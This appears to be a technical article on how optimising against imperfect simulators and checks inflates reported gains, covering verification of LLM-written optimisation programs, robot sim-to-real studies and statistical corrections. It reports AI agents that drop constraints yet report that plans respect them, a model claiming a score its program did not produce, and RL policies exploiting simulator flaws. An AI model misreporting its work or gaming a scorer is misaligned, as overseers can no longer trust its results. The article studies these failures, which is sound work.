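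This test misses any rule that makes no difference on the day tested. If one van can carry all of Monday's parcels, a program that leaves out the weight limit will still find the right routes for Monday, but it may overload the van on Tuesday.

Luo and colleagues propose an alternative, *constraint injection*, which tests the rules directly. They take one legal set of routes and several illegal ones, each breaking one kind of rule, and make the program evaluate each set in turn. A correct program accepts the legal set and rejects the illegal ones. Of 7,347 programs that had passed the cost test, 550 (7.5%) failed this one. Of those, 450 were missing a rule and the other 100 contained a restriction that excluded legal routes.

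| Missing rule | Programs |
|---|---|
| Visit every customer, with no loops cut off from the depot | 268 |
| Delivery time windows | 56 |
| Deliveries before return pickups | 44 |
| Vehicle capacity | 30 |
| Route length | 24 |
| Capacity of separate compartments | 21 |
| Pickup and drop-off rules | 7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 generated the programs over several rounds of producing training data, so 7.5% isn't a general error rate for either model. The tests also don't cover every rule and can miss errors that appear only when several rules interact.

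Luo and colleagues then trained a small model with these tests as part of its reward. It solved 93% of 700 benchmark problems, compared with 89% for a version trained without them. But the benchmark checks only the lowest cost, so some of the problems counted as solved may still have a rule missing.

Constraint injection needs a correct program to label the test routes, and a company that asks an agent to write its first model won't have one. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) instead tests properties that any correct model must have, such as that more of a resource can never make the best result worse. A program with no weight limit would pass that test, because adding capacity changes nothing, but setting the capacity to zero would reveal the missing limit.

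An agent can miss or drop a limit at several stages. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks written in ordinary business language. One involves a factory whose inspectors can check only 200 metres of material per shift. An agent may not recognise this as a limit, which the paper calls constraint blindness. It may recognise the limit but leave it out of the mathematical model, or include it in the model but not in the code. The agent may then report that the plan respects the limit. Agents may also treat a task as a familiar textbook problem. Another task looks like a puzzle about cutting rolls with little waste, but most of the difficulty lies in deciding when to move rolls between the store and the workshop.

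This list comes from earlier research and an analysis of the tasks, so it doesn't show how common each failure is. The benchmark's scores suggest that errors tend to start in the mathematical model. Five older AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, did better at writing code that matched their own mathematical model than at getting that model right. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest overall score, about 2.9 out of 5, but scored only about 1.65 for the correctness of its mathematical models. Another Claude model did part of the grading, which may have favoured Claude Sonnet 4. Some errors arose in the code. In a task about splitting engineers into two teams, Qwen3.5-Plus reported a score of 189, but its program mishandled the rule keeping mentors with their trainees and produced 175.

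## When does a simulator still pick the right policy?

A simulator that inflates scores still picks the right policy if it ranks the best one first, and Lyu and colleagues believe ride-hailing replays do this. Whether a simulator ranks the best policy first depends on how much its errors differ between candidates.

### Errors that cancel

The simulator without lorries understates every plan's delay by three seconds. A simulator that leaves out the time lost at each change of the lights understates delay most for plans that change the lights often, such as plan B.

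| | Plan A | Plan B | Lower delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 38 s | 40 s | A |
| Simulator without lorries | 35 s | 37 s | A |
| Simulator without lost time | 37 s | 34 s | B |

Song, Nelson and Hong (2015), in *Input Uncertainty and Indifference-Zone Ranking & Selection*, analyse this for simulators whose inputs, such as the arrival rate of cars, come from a limited amount of real data. In simplified notation, the score of plan *i* in run *j* is

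$$Y_{ij} = \mu_i + c + d_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where μ_i is the plan's true value, *c* an error shared by all plans, *d_i* an error specific to plan *i*, and ε_ij the luck of that run. Subtracting one plan's score from another's removes *c*, and averaging over many runs shrinks ε. The difference between the two plans' specific errors remains. More runs can't reduce it, because every run uses the same wrong arrival rate, and common random numbers don't help either.

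The simulator can reliably pick the best plan only if its lead over the others is large enough, and the lead required grows with the number of candidates. If the errors specific to each plan are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about one second, Song and colleagues' formula implies that the best plan needs a lead of 2.3 seconds with two plans, 3.4 with ten and 4.3 with a hundred to have a 95% chance of being chosen. Even unlimited computing time would not reduce these leads.

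The same analysis also supports simulator tuning. Song and colleagues point out that uncertain inputs may hardly affect the choice of plan, even when they make each plan's score very uncertain. A city that has badly misjudged its traffic can still choose well if heavier traffic hurts all the plans about equally. *Input-output uncertainty comparisons for optimization via simulation* (2016) uses this idea in a procedure that computes confidence intervals for the difference between each candidate and the best of the others, accounting for uncertainty in both the inputs and the simulation output.

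However, the model assumes that any systematic bias is the same for every plan, which Song and colleagues call a strong assumption. A simulator with free switching violates this assumption because it always favours short cycles.

### Near-perfect correlations

Robotics has some of the most direct evidence, because researchers can run the same policies in a simulator and on a real robot. *GSWorld* (2025) gives an example of an error shared by two policies. In a can-stacking task, the ACT policy succeeded 42% of the time in simulation and 50% on the robot, while Pi0 succeeded 32% of the time in simulation and 40% on the robot. Both success rates were eight points too low in simulation, so the ten-point gap between the policies was the same as on the robot.

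Studies usually summarise the agreement between simulated and real scores with a correlation, which is 1 when real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network as the simulator, reports a correlation of 0.989 between its scores for eight policies and a leaderboard of real-robot results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real tasks. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain.

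Simulators can also help engineers decide when to stop training. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), one policy for packing a toy performed best after 5,000 training steps and much worse by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) finds strong correlations between simulated and real performance for partly and fully trained versions of four policies.

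A high correlation is easier to achieve when the policies' real success rates differ a lot. Suppose these rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.989 with the simulated ones. If everything is normally distributed, the simulator's policy-specific error is about three points, and the simulator ranks a random pair correctly 95% of the time. Late in a search, the finalists' real success rates might have a standard deviation of only two points. With the same three-point error, the correlation falls to 0.56 and the simulator ranks 69% of pairs correctly. Those mistakes sacrifice little real performance because the finalists are nearly equal, but only if the error stays at three points.

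Conversely, a simulator whose rankings correlate poorly with reality can still pick the right policy. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies in three simulators and on real robots, while changing the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. The simulators' average rank correlations with reality were only 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70. Even so, in the published rankings, the simulators put the right policy first in 8 of 11 comparisons. However, always choosing π0.5, a strong policy, would also have been right eight times.

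### Six policies and a plastic aubergine

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, report much worse choices. They tested six policies in SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces particular laboratory scenes, and on a real robot arm, where people ran the tests. The tasks were opening and closing a drawer and moving a plastic aubergine to a basket or a sink. The table shows how picking the policy with the most simulated successes would have turned out. All figures are out of 50 attempts.

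| Task | Simulator's top policy | Simulated successes | Real successes | Best policy's real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | Open π0 | 34 | 24 | 40 |
| Close drawer | SuSIE | 41 | 13 | 49 |
| Aubergine to basket | Open π0 | 45 | 7 | 38 |
| Aubergine to sink | Open π0 | 6 | 47 | 47 |

The simulator ranked the best policy first only in the sink task, where the simulated score was furthest from the real result. Open π0 succeeded 6 times in simulation and 47 times on the real robot, where no other policy succeeded. Some luck was involved, since the runner-up in simulation had 3 successes, only 3 fewer than Open π0.

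Zhou and colleagues cite drawer opening as a task where simulation matched reality well. The simulator did separate the three good policies from the three that almost always failed, but it ranked the third-best policy first. An engineer who chose that policy would have had 16 fewer successes in 50 trials than with the best one.

The six policies had learned from recordings of real robots, so none of these errors came from tuning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others, which is the specific error *d_i*. Zhou's team built the drawer scene and the sink task, so the results may not reflect how SIMPLER performs on its original scenes.

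One solution is to run real tests with less human labour. In one system, a trained model resets the scene after each attempt and another classifies the attempt as a success or failure, so the robot can run day and night with about three human interventions per 24 hours. The results had an average correlation of 0.942 with those of tests run by people.

### Robots that slid along walls

A single wrong rule in a simulator can cause a large policy-specific error. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) studied Habitat, a simulator used for a robot navigation competition that year. They scanned a real room, imported the scan into Habitat, and had nine trained models navigate both the real room and the simulated one. The real tests took about 40 hours.

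In the Habitat simulator, a robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped when it touched something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. Models trained by reinforcement learning used this to cut corners, and some of their measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible path.

With sliding on, nearly every model succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. Switching sliding off raised the correlation between simulated and real success from 0.18 to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs of models that the simulator ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

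Kadian and colleagues chose the new setting by trying 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise on the same nine models, so the optimiser's curse applies to the choice of simulator too. The correlation of 0.844 is probably a little higher than it would be with new models. But the original and final settings both had no motor noise, so the improvement comes entirely from changing the sliding setting, and that change also makes physical sense.

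Three of the nine models were trained with sliding on. Averaging the published path scores separately for these three and the other six shows the effect of training in the faulty simulator.

| Models | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Six trained without it | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With sliding on, the simulator overstated the first group's score by 0.16 and the second's by 0.08. With sliding off, it understated them by 0.04 and 0.05. The repair therefore cut the simulator's bias towards the first group from 0.08 to 0.01. The groups are small, and the three models had also trained without motor noise, so sliding may not explain the whole difference.

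The faulty simulator did still put the best real model first, by 0.81 to 0.80. With sliding off, that model's lead grew to 0.06.

### Checked on one set of policies, used on another

The Habitat figures suggest why a simulator that passes a test on existing policies may fail on the policy tuned in it. A validation study measures the simulator's errors on the policies available. In *AutoEval*, *GSWorld* and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, those policies had learned from real data, so they mostly do things that a real robot has done before. Nobody selected them for scoring well in the simulator.

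Tuning changes both conditions. If a city validates the free-switching junction simulator on cycles of 40 to 90 seconds, even a near-perfect correlation doesn't show how accurate the simulator is for the 20-second cycle that the search will produce. In Song and colleagues' model, the specific errors average out over the data the city might have collected, but a search favours the candidates whose errors most inflate their scores.

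*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) points out that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its score in simulation. It tests each skill in many automatically generated scenes so that a policy can't easily fit the peculiarities of one. This helps with errors that vary between scenes, but not with errors common to all of them, such as a simulated robot sliding along walls.

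Briefly training policies in a simulator can make its scores more informative. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, brief training on demonstrations from the best of the three simulators raised its average rank correlation with real-world results from 0.70 to 0.875, probably because its unfamiliar graphics no longer confused the policies. According to the study, too much of this training fits a policy to fixed movements and hides how well it copes with change. The policies were also learning by copying demonstrations, which exploits a simulator's flaws less than searching for a high score does.

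### Limiting the search to familiar actions

Another approach is to let the search choose only among actions that the policy already learned from real data. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, state what a simulator would have to get right for this to work. They call a policy *realisable* if every combination of situation and action that it reaches in simulation could also occur in reality. Their rank-preservation assumption is that for any two realisable policies π and π′,

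$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') \;\Rightarrow\; J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{real}}(\pi').$$

The best-scoring realisable policy in the simulator is also the best one in reality if the simulator ranks the realisable policies in the right order, even if their scores are wrong by any amount. The scores for impossible behaviour can be absurd, provided that the search never considers it.

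Yu and colleagues use a *support constraint* to stay among realisable policies. The support of a policy is the set of actions it could produce in a given situation, however rarely. Their base policy learns from human demonstrations and turns random numbers into robot movements. They freeze it and use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a second policy that picks those numbers. The second policy can make a rare but fast movement common, but it can't add a new one. The approach also relies on the assumption that choosing differently among the base policy's actions never leads to a situation that is impossible in reality.

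They tested the method on eight tasks with a multi-fingered robot hand, including screwing in a light bulb and putting a plate in a rack. These are average success rates:

| Method | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| No constraint | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for straying from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the base policy | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Support constraint | 76.1% | 79.2% |
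| Support constraint plus small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Unconstrained tuning raised the simulated score by 60 points but lowered the real score by 20. In a task that required pushing a ball into a goal, the tuned policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only in simulation. The base policy's simulated score was very low partly because the simulator used a wider range of starting positions and physical conditions than the real tests.

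On average, the simulator ranked the five tuned policies correctly, but it also ranked all of them above the base policy, and two were worse than the base policy in reality. The policy with the highest simulated score on a task was the best in reality, or tied for best, in only four of the eight tasks. In the plate task, the policy trained with a penalty for straying scored 67.5% in simulation and never succeeded in reality. It had learned to move the rack until the simulator counted the plate as in place. The support-constrained policy with small corrections scored slightly lower in simulation, at 65.6%, but succeeded 90% of the time on the robot.

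These failures are consistent with the rank-preservation assumption, which excludes policies that depend on impossible events, and they show why that restriction is needed. There is less evidence that the assumption holds for the policies it does cover. The two support-constrained versions had different real success rates on four tasks, and the simulator ordered them correctly on three. On the fourth, picking up a cube, the version that scored one point higher in simulation succeeded 75% of the time in reality, against 100% for the other. Each task had only 8 to 24 real trials. The better version can also take actions slightly outside the support, which is safe only if those nearby actions are realisable too.

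Yu and colleagues justify the assumption by citing *PolaRiS* (2025), which found that simulation ranked real-world policies accurately in six paired environments. But *PolaRiS* tested policies in simulated environments that weren't used to train them, whereas Yu and colleagues train in the simulator that produces the score. Staying within the support makes the tuned policy more like those researchers have checked, so the evidence is more relevant than it would be for an unconstrained search. The simulator can still rank policies in the wrong order, because its scores for familiar actions can be wrong too. In Flynn's genetic-circuit experiment, every candidate was a valid design, yet more search helped or hurt depending on which property the reference simulator measured.

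The constraint also limits what tuning can achieve. When Yu and colleagues tuned a bottle-grasping policy to pick up a carrot, it succeeded 67% of the time, because it already used a suitable pinch on the neck of the bottle. Tuning failed for a cup-grasping policy that lacked this pinch. Demonstrations that include mistakes can therefore be useful. For picking up a cube, replacing 40 clean demonstrations with 40 in which the operator missed or dropped the cube and tried again did not improve the base policy, but it raised the real-world success rate after tuning from 40% to 100%.

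## Which corrections reduce the bias, and how should gains be reported?

Restricting a search to familiar actions removes some ways of exploiting a simulator, but the winning agent's score still needs correcting before a city relies on it. The right correction depends on what caused the error. More runs reduce error from chance, but not error from something the simulator leaves out, such as pedestrians.

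### Running the winner again

For noise, the simplest correction is to throw away the score that won and run the winner again with fresh random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random-number generator, so new seeds produce new cars. The errors in the new score V′ played no part in the selection, and therefore

$$E[V'_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}] = 0.$$

In the normal example, the best of ten candidates scored 4.4%, but its true value was 2.2%. Sixteen fresh runs of that candidate would give an estimate centred on 2.2%, with a standard error of half a percentage point. The baseline needs fresh runs too, preferably with the same cars as the candidate's runs.

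The new score is unbiased only if nobody selects on it. If engineers reject a winner because its new score is poor, then test the runner-up and continue until a plan passes, the passing score will again be biased upward.

Rerunning the simulator with fresh seeds tests the plan on new traffic generated under the same assumptions. Testing it on held-out scenarios, such as recorded mornings that weren't used in the search, also shows whether the plan was fitted to particular days. Neither check can reveal an error common to every scenario, which is why splitting the data didn't protect the refugee models.

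### Shrinking the winning score

When reruns are expensive, engineers can correct the winning score by calculation. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each noisy score with a prior belief about what candidates are usually worth. In the earlier normal example, the prior was that true gains average zero with variance τ², the noise had variance σ², and a fraction λ of each score survived. If the true gains average *m* instead, the same reasoning applies to G − m and v − m, which gives

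$$E[G \mid V=v] = m + \lambda(v-m), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The variance of the corrected estimate is λσ². The correction doesn't depend on how many candidates the engineers tried, but it can change which plan ranks first. Suppose *m* is zero and τ and σ are both two percentage points. If one plan scores 5% in a single run and another averages 4% over four runs, the first score shrinks to 2.5% and the second only to 3.2%, so the second plan ranks first.

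Engineers rarely know *m* and τ, but they can estimate them from the candidates' scores with a hierarchical model. In his post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one he co-wrote a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

DiDi's tuned dispatcher provides a reported gain to try this on. In five live trials, it changed driver income by 1.98%, 1.26%, 0.28%, −0.74% and 0.15%. The results average 0.59% and have a variance of 1.11, which combines real differences between cities with noise in the trials. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, its variance is 0.49, which leaves 0.62 for real differences. Then λ is 0.56, and City I's 1.98% shrinks to

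$$0.59 + 0.56 \times (1.98 - 0.59) \approx 1.4\%.$$

If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the estimate would be 1.9%, and if it were 1 point, the estimate would be 0.7%. City I is one of the two larger cities, so its trial was probably less noisy than the others and its result should be shrunk less.

### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of one percentage point, but the engineers assume two, which is also the standard deviation of the noise. On average, the best of ten candidates will show a measured gain of about 3.4%. The engineers will shrink this to 1.7%, but the candidate's true gain will average only 0.7%.

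Even with the right variances, shrinkage can overestimate the winner if the errors have heavy tails. In the glitch example, the best of a thousand candidates scored about 33%, but its true value was about 1.5%. Including the glitches raises the noise variance to 13, so λ is 4/17 and the corrected forecast is 7.8%, still about five times too high. James and Stein proved that shrinkage reduces the total squared error across a group of estimates whatever the true values are. But their theorem assumes normal noise and doesn't guarantee a smaller error for the group's most extreme member.

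A tuning search also makes the prior hard to estimate. It proposes new candidates close to earlier winners, so the spread of a random first batch is a poor guide to the spread among the finalists.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) proposes a more flexible correction, which uses information from many A/B tests but shrinks each test's estimate by its own factor. In simulations and in evaluations at Meta, it reduced bias more than existing methods did and produced more trustworthy intervals, even when the data substantially violated its assumptions.

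A/B tests measure real users, so noise is a large part of their error. A simulator's results can vary little between runs and still be wrong. GenMatch's simulated gain of 0.55% varied by only 0.03 points between runs, so any reasonable prior would leave it almost unchanged, but the live gain was 4.89%.

### SPOTA and uncertain parameters

If engineers don't know a parameter's true value, they can use domain randomisation to train across many plausible values. That raises the question of how many simulator versions are enough. Muratore and colleagues answered it with an algorithm called Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA), which works as follows:

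1. Draw a set of simulator versions at random and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets and train a rival policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each rival on the versions that the rival trained on, with the same random seeds for both. Record how far the candidate falls short.
4. If a rival does worse than the candidate on some version, use the result of a better rival, or record zero if there isn't one.
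5. Resample the recorded shortfalls to get an upper confidence bound on their average. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, enlarge the sets and start again.

The rivals have an advantage because they are tested on the simulator versions they trained on. On average, the measured shortfall equals the candidate's regret plus the simulation optimisation bias, so a small shortfall means that both are small. This holds only if the rivals are nearly optimal for their own versions, which RL can't guarantee. The procedure also needs a lot of simulated data. With ten rivals and sets of equal size, only one eleventh of it trains the policy that the robot will use.

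Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two machines, one that tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single simulator version solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. SPOTA's policies mostly succeeded, but so did those of EPOpt, an older method that also randomises the simulator but lacks SPOTA's stopping rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence for domain randomisation but only weak evidence that the stopping rule helps.

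All the policies lost more performance on the cart than on the plate. Muratore and colleagues blame effects their simulator left out, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. SPOTA's confidence bound applies only if the real machine resembles one of the randomised versions, and they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this.

Muratore and colleagues point to a 2019 method by Chebotar and others that uses data from the real robot to adjust the range of simulator versions. Engineers don't have to set the range by hand, but the method requires robot time and can't adjust a parameter that the simulator doesn't have. Randomisation can also hurt, as it did at one junction in the traffic benchmark.

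### Caution that made designs worse

A more cautious approach is to optimise for the least favourable versions of the simulator instead of the average. Flynn tested this and several other approaches on the genetic-circuit problem in 1,280 runs, 40 for each combination of two gate libraries, two reference properties and eight ways of scoring designs during the search. Each run had a budget equivalent to two seconds of computing. A reference evaluation of signal quality used as much of the budget as 67 simplified-simulator evaluations, and one of growth burden used as much as 2.2.

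The table shows four of the eight scoring methods. A value of zero means the search did as well as the simplified simulator's top-ranked design, and one means it found the best design according to the reference. A negative value means the search did worse than the simplified simulator's top-ranked design.

| Score used in the search | Yeast, growth burden | Yeast, signal quality | *E. coli*, growth burden | *E. coli*, signal quality |
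|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator | 0.007 | −0.720 | −0.724 | 0.155 |
| Cheap simulator, risk-averse | 0.152 | −3.499 | −1.978 | 0.063 |
| Cheap simulator with a learned correction | 0.770 | Over budget | −0.479 | Over budget |
| Reference simulator only | 0.944 | −2.168 | 0.555 | 0.433 |

The risk-averse score is the average of the worst 5% of predictions from eight copies of the simplified simulator, each with slightly different parameters. With eight copies, this amounts to the lowest prediction. The risk-averse score did worse than the simplified simulator's ordinary score in three of the four cases.

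Caution of this kind helps only if the copies disagree about the designs that the simplified simulator overrates, and they mostly didn't. The typical rank correlation between the copies' disagreement and a design's true shortfall was 0.094. Flynn varied the copies' parameters but not their structure, so no copy included the load that a circuit puts on its cell. In a separate analysis of 608 risk-averse choices, 61 were better than the ordinary choice, 137 were worse and 410 made no difference.

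The learned correction uses 64 reference evaluations to train a model that predicts the simplified simulator's error. It worked well for growth burden in yeast but much less well in *E. coli*, and for signal quality the 64 evaluations alone would have used twice the budget. Such models were also less accurate on the designs that the optimisers returned, where accuracy matters most. For signal quality, they typically explained only 21% of the variation in the error on those designs, compared with 52–97% on randomly chosen ones.

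Using only the reference simulator isn't always safe either. Two seconds allowed about 32 evaluations of signal quality, and in yeast neither search algorithm moved beyond its starting designs.

### A third of the budget for the finalists

Flynn's best simple rule ranks the designs in the simplified simulator, re-scores the top ones in the reference simulator using 34% of the budget, and selects the design with the best reference score. Flynn tested the rule on 360 combinations of library, circuit layout, reference property and budget. Excess regret here means regret above the lowest achievable in each case.

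| Rule | Mean excess regret |
|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 0.305 |
| Reference simulator only | 0.034 |
| Re-score the top designs with 34% of the budget | 0.016 |

Re-scoring beat the simplified simulator in 330 of the 360 cases. Against the reference alone, it won 161, tied 37 and lost 162, so its lower average comes from avoiding large losses rather than winning more often.

Flynn chose the 34% share using the same 360 cases, so the 0.016 is probably somewhat optimistic, and no other gene library was available to test it. Choosing this one number is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.305 and 0.016, but the much smaller advantage over using only the reference is less certain.

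The reference also has to measure the property being selected for. Flynn tried another rule that first checks how well the two simulators' rankings agree and then decides how to spend the budget. When the rule checked agreement on signal quality but the choice was for growth burden, regret rose by as much as 0.355.

Re-scoring can't find a good plan if all the finalists share the same flaw. Suppose a junction simulator ignores the time lost when signals change, and so ranks cycles of 20, 21 and 22 seconds highest. Re-scoring them in the reference simulator will show that all three are poor, but not that 48 seconds is best. The engineers should include some dissimilar plans among the finalists or, better, add the lost time to the first simulator and search again. They should also run the winner again on fresh seeds in the reference simulator, because its re-scored result is again the best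 of several.

### Choosing a policy that real data can test

Another option is to evaluate a policy using records of past decisions, but few of these records are relevant to a policy very different from past practice. This problem made inverse probability weighting so imprecise for the refugees, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* addresses it.

Suppose person *n* received treatment *T_n*, with outcome *Y_n*. The old policy had probability π°_n(T_n) of giving that treatment, and the new one would have probability π_n(T_n). Inverse probability weighting estimates the gain as

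$$\hat\tau = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} Y_n\left(\frac{\pi_n(T_n)}{\pi^{\circ}_n(T_n)} - 1\right).$$

Dividing the estimated gain by its standard error gives a z-score, and a high z-score is strong evidence of a gain. The method finds the policies with the best trade-offs between expected gain and expected z-score. A decision maker picks one of these policies, then tests it on outcomes that the search didn't use.

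For example, suppose a coin toss assigned everyone to one of two training courses. Choosing the right course would help half the people by ten points and the other half by one point, and everyone's outcomes would be about equally noisy. A policy that chooses for everyone has an expected gain proportional to 10 + 1 and a standard error proportional to √2. A policy that chooses only for the first half and keeps tossing a coin for the rest gives up an eleventh of the gain but raises the expected z-score by about 29%.

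Splitting the data works here because the test uses real outcomes instead of the predictions of a second model with the same flaw. The method requires that past records show how likely each decision was and that everyone had some chance of every treatment. It also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which is false for ride-hailing passengers who compete for the same drivers. If no city has tried a 20-second cycle, past data can't show what one would do.

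### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Simulated trials are cheap but biased, and real ones are unbiased but expensive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them in a method called SureSim. They run a robot policy in *n* real situations, recreate those situations in a simulator, and also simulate *N* more. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

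$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i),$$

where *f* is a simulated score and *Y* a real one. The second term measures the simulator's average error for this policy and removes it.

With a very large number of simulated trials, the remaining variance is Var(Y − f)/n, where Y is the real score, f is the paired simulated score and n is the number of real trials. Real trials alone give a variance of Var(Y)/n. Simulation therefore helps only if the difference between paired scores varies less than the real scores do. If simulated and real scores have the same variance, the correlation between them must be above one half.

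Badithela and colleagues used SureSim to evaluate a policy for placing objects on a plate, with 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation and up to 700 more tested only in simulation. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the 90% interval for the policy's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over a quarter fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed to reach the same precision. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over a fifth fewer. When they limited that policy to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation brought no benefit.

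The real situations must be a random sample of those that matter, and the extra simulated ones must come from the same distribution. The experiment met the second condition only approximately, because the extra objects came from a separate online collection. SureSim evaluates one policy at a time and doesn't improve it. If engineers use the same trials to choose among ten policies, the winner's interval no longer has its stated reliability. They can either widen each interval to allow for the ten comparisons or run new trials for the winner.

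Researchers cannot use the simulator's error on the baseline to correct the tuned agent's result. At the hypothetical junction, the simulator understated delay by three seconds for the old plan but by seven for the tuned one.

### Tuning the simulator to choose well

Engineers usually adjust a simulator until its predictions match reality. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, adjust it until the policy that it produces does well in reality. If θ stands for the simulator's parameters, the problem is

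$$\max_\theta\, J_{\text{real}}(\pi_\theta) \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi J_{\text{sim}}(\pi;\theta).$$

The algorithm trains a policy in the simulator and calculates how that policy would change if each simulator parameter changed slightly. It then runs the policy on the real system, adjusts the simulator parameters in the direction that should improve real performance, and repeats.

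In one demonstration, a simulated drone had to hover at a chosen point, and a second copy of the simulator stood in for reality. The training simulator initially set the drone's mass to half its true value, which made the policy hover in the wrong place. Tuning the simulator closed the gap, but the final mass was still not the true one. Because the tuned simulator produced a good policy without being physically accurate, there is no reason to treat its scores as forecasts of real performance.

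The method needs repeated trials on the real system and a simulator smooth enough for its sensitivity to be calculated. It finds only a local optimum, and it can't fix a simulator that lacks the necessary parameter. In the free-switching simulator, for example, the shortest cycle scores best however the traffic level is adjusted, so the engineers would first have to add a parameter for lost time.

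### Experiments after the world has changed

A simulator that was once accurate can go out of date, and data from the current policy may not reveal it. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that sells out. The owner learns that customers bought everything on the shelf but not whether they would have bought more. Refitting the simulator to those sales won't show that a larger order has become profitable.

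If the better order's advantage increases by δ each week, missing such a change leads to a total loss of about δ*T*²/2 after *T* weeks.

Parikh and colleagues compare four responses: leaving the simulator alone, refitting it to whatever data the current policy produces, continuing to try other actions everywhere, and running a randomised experiment on some units for a fixed period. They limit the experiment's loss, as calculated with the refitted simulator.

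If nothing has changed, no response beats the original policy. Refitting is enough when the change has ended and the new best action can be identified from the current policy's data. Experiments can do better than refitting when those data aren't enough to identify it, or when conditions keep changing too fast for refitting to keep up.

In simulated fleets of vending machines, no response improved on the original policy by more than a few percent when ordering the wrong stock was cheap. When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at only a few machines, refitting did best if the current policy's best action had changed. Experiments usually did best once the change had reached many machines.

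A company with hundreds of machines or a city with hundreds of junctions can try a new plan on a random few, but this isn't possible in a city with only one junction. The loss limit may also not hold, because a simulator that is wrong about a plan may also be wrong about the losses from trying it. Nor can an experiment show what would happen in conditions that none of the units reach.

### A reporting procedure

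A single simulated gain leaves out most of the information needed to judge it. The table shows a fuller report for an imaginary city that is considering a learned signal controller. Each gain is a cut in average delay.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 400, over three searches |
| Original simulated gain over the installed timings | 6.0 s |
| Gain over fixed timings tuned with equal effort | 4.1 s |
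| Same policies, fresh seeds and held-out mornings | 3.3 s |
| Same policies, constraints enforced | −0.5 s |
| Both policies retuned under the constraints, fresh seeds | 1.8 s |
| Live gain over the retuned fixed timings | 1.2 s (95% interval 0.1 to 2.3) |

The number of candidates should include abandoned searches and any versions that an AI agent tested before submitting one. Readers can use this number to put a limit on the effect of luck, even if nobody has rerun the winner. For 400 candidates, the earlier formula gives an upper limit of 3.5 standard errors on the average inflation of the winning score, or about 1.7 seconds if each score has a standard error of half a second.

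Tuning the baseline reduces the original gain by 1.9 seconds, an improvement the city could have had without a learned controller. Tuning both policies with equal effort means using the same number of simulator runs and the same traffic data for each. Both then need fresh runs because the search selected both, and here those runs reduce the gain by another 0.8 seconds.

The constraints should come from the junction's operators as well as the simulator's documentation. In this example, they include pedestrian crossing times, clearance intervals and delayed commands. Enforcing them turns the gain into a loss of 0.5 seconds. Retuning both policies recovers 2.3 seconds, which leaves a gain of 1.8 seconds. The report should list every constraint so that readers can spot any that are missing. If a more detailed simulator exists, the engineers should use it for these rows and say so.

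For the live result, the city could divide the trial into pairs of days and run each policy on one day of each pair, in random order. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of three seconds, 30 pairs give a standard error of 0.55 seconds, which produces the interval in the table. The city should fix the length of the trial in advance, since stopping when the result looks good is another way of selecting on noise.

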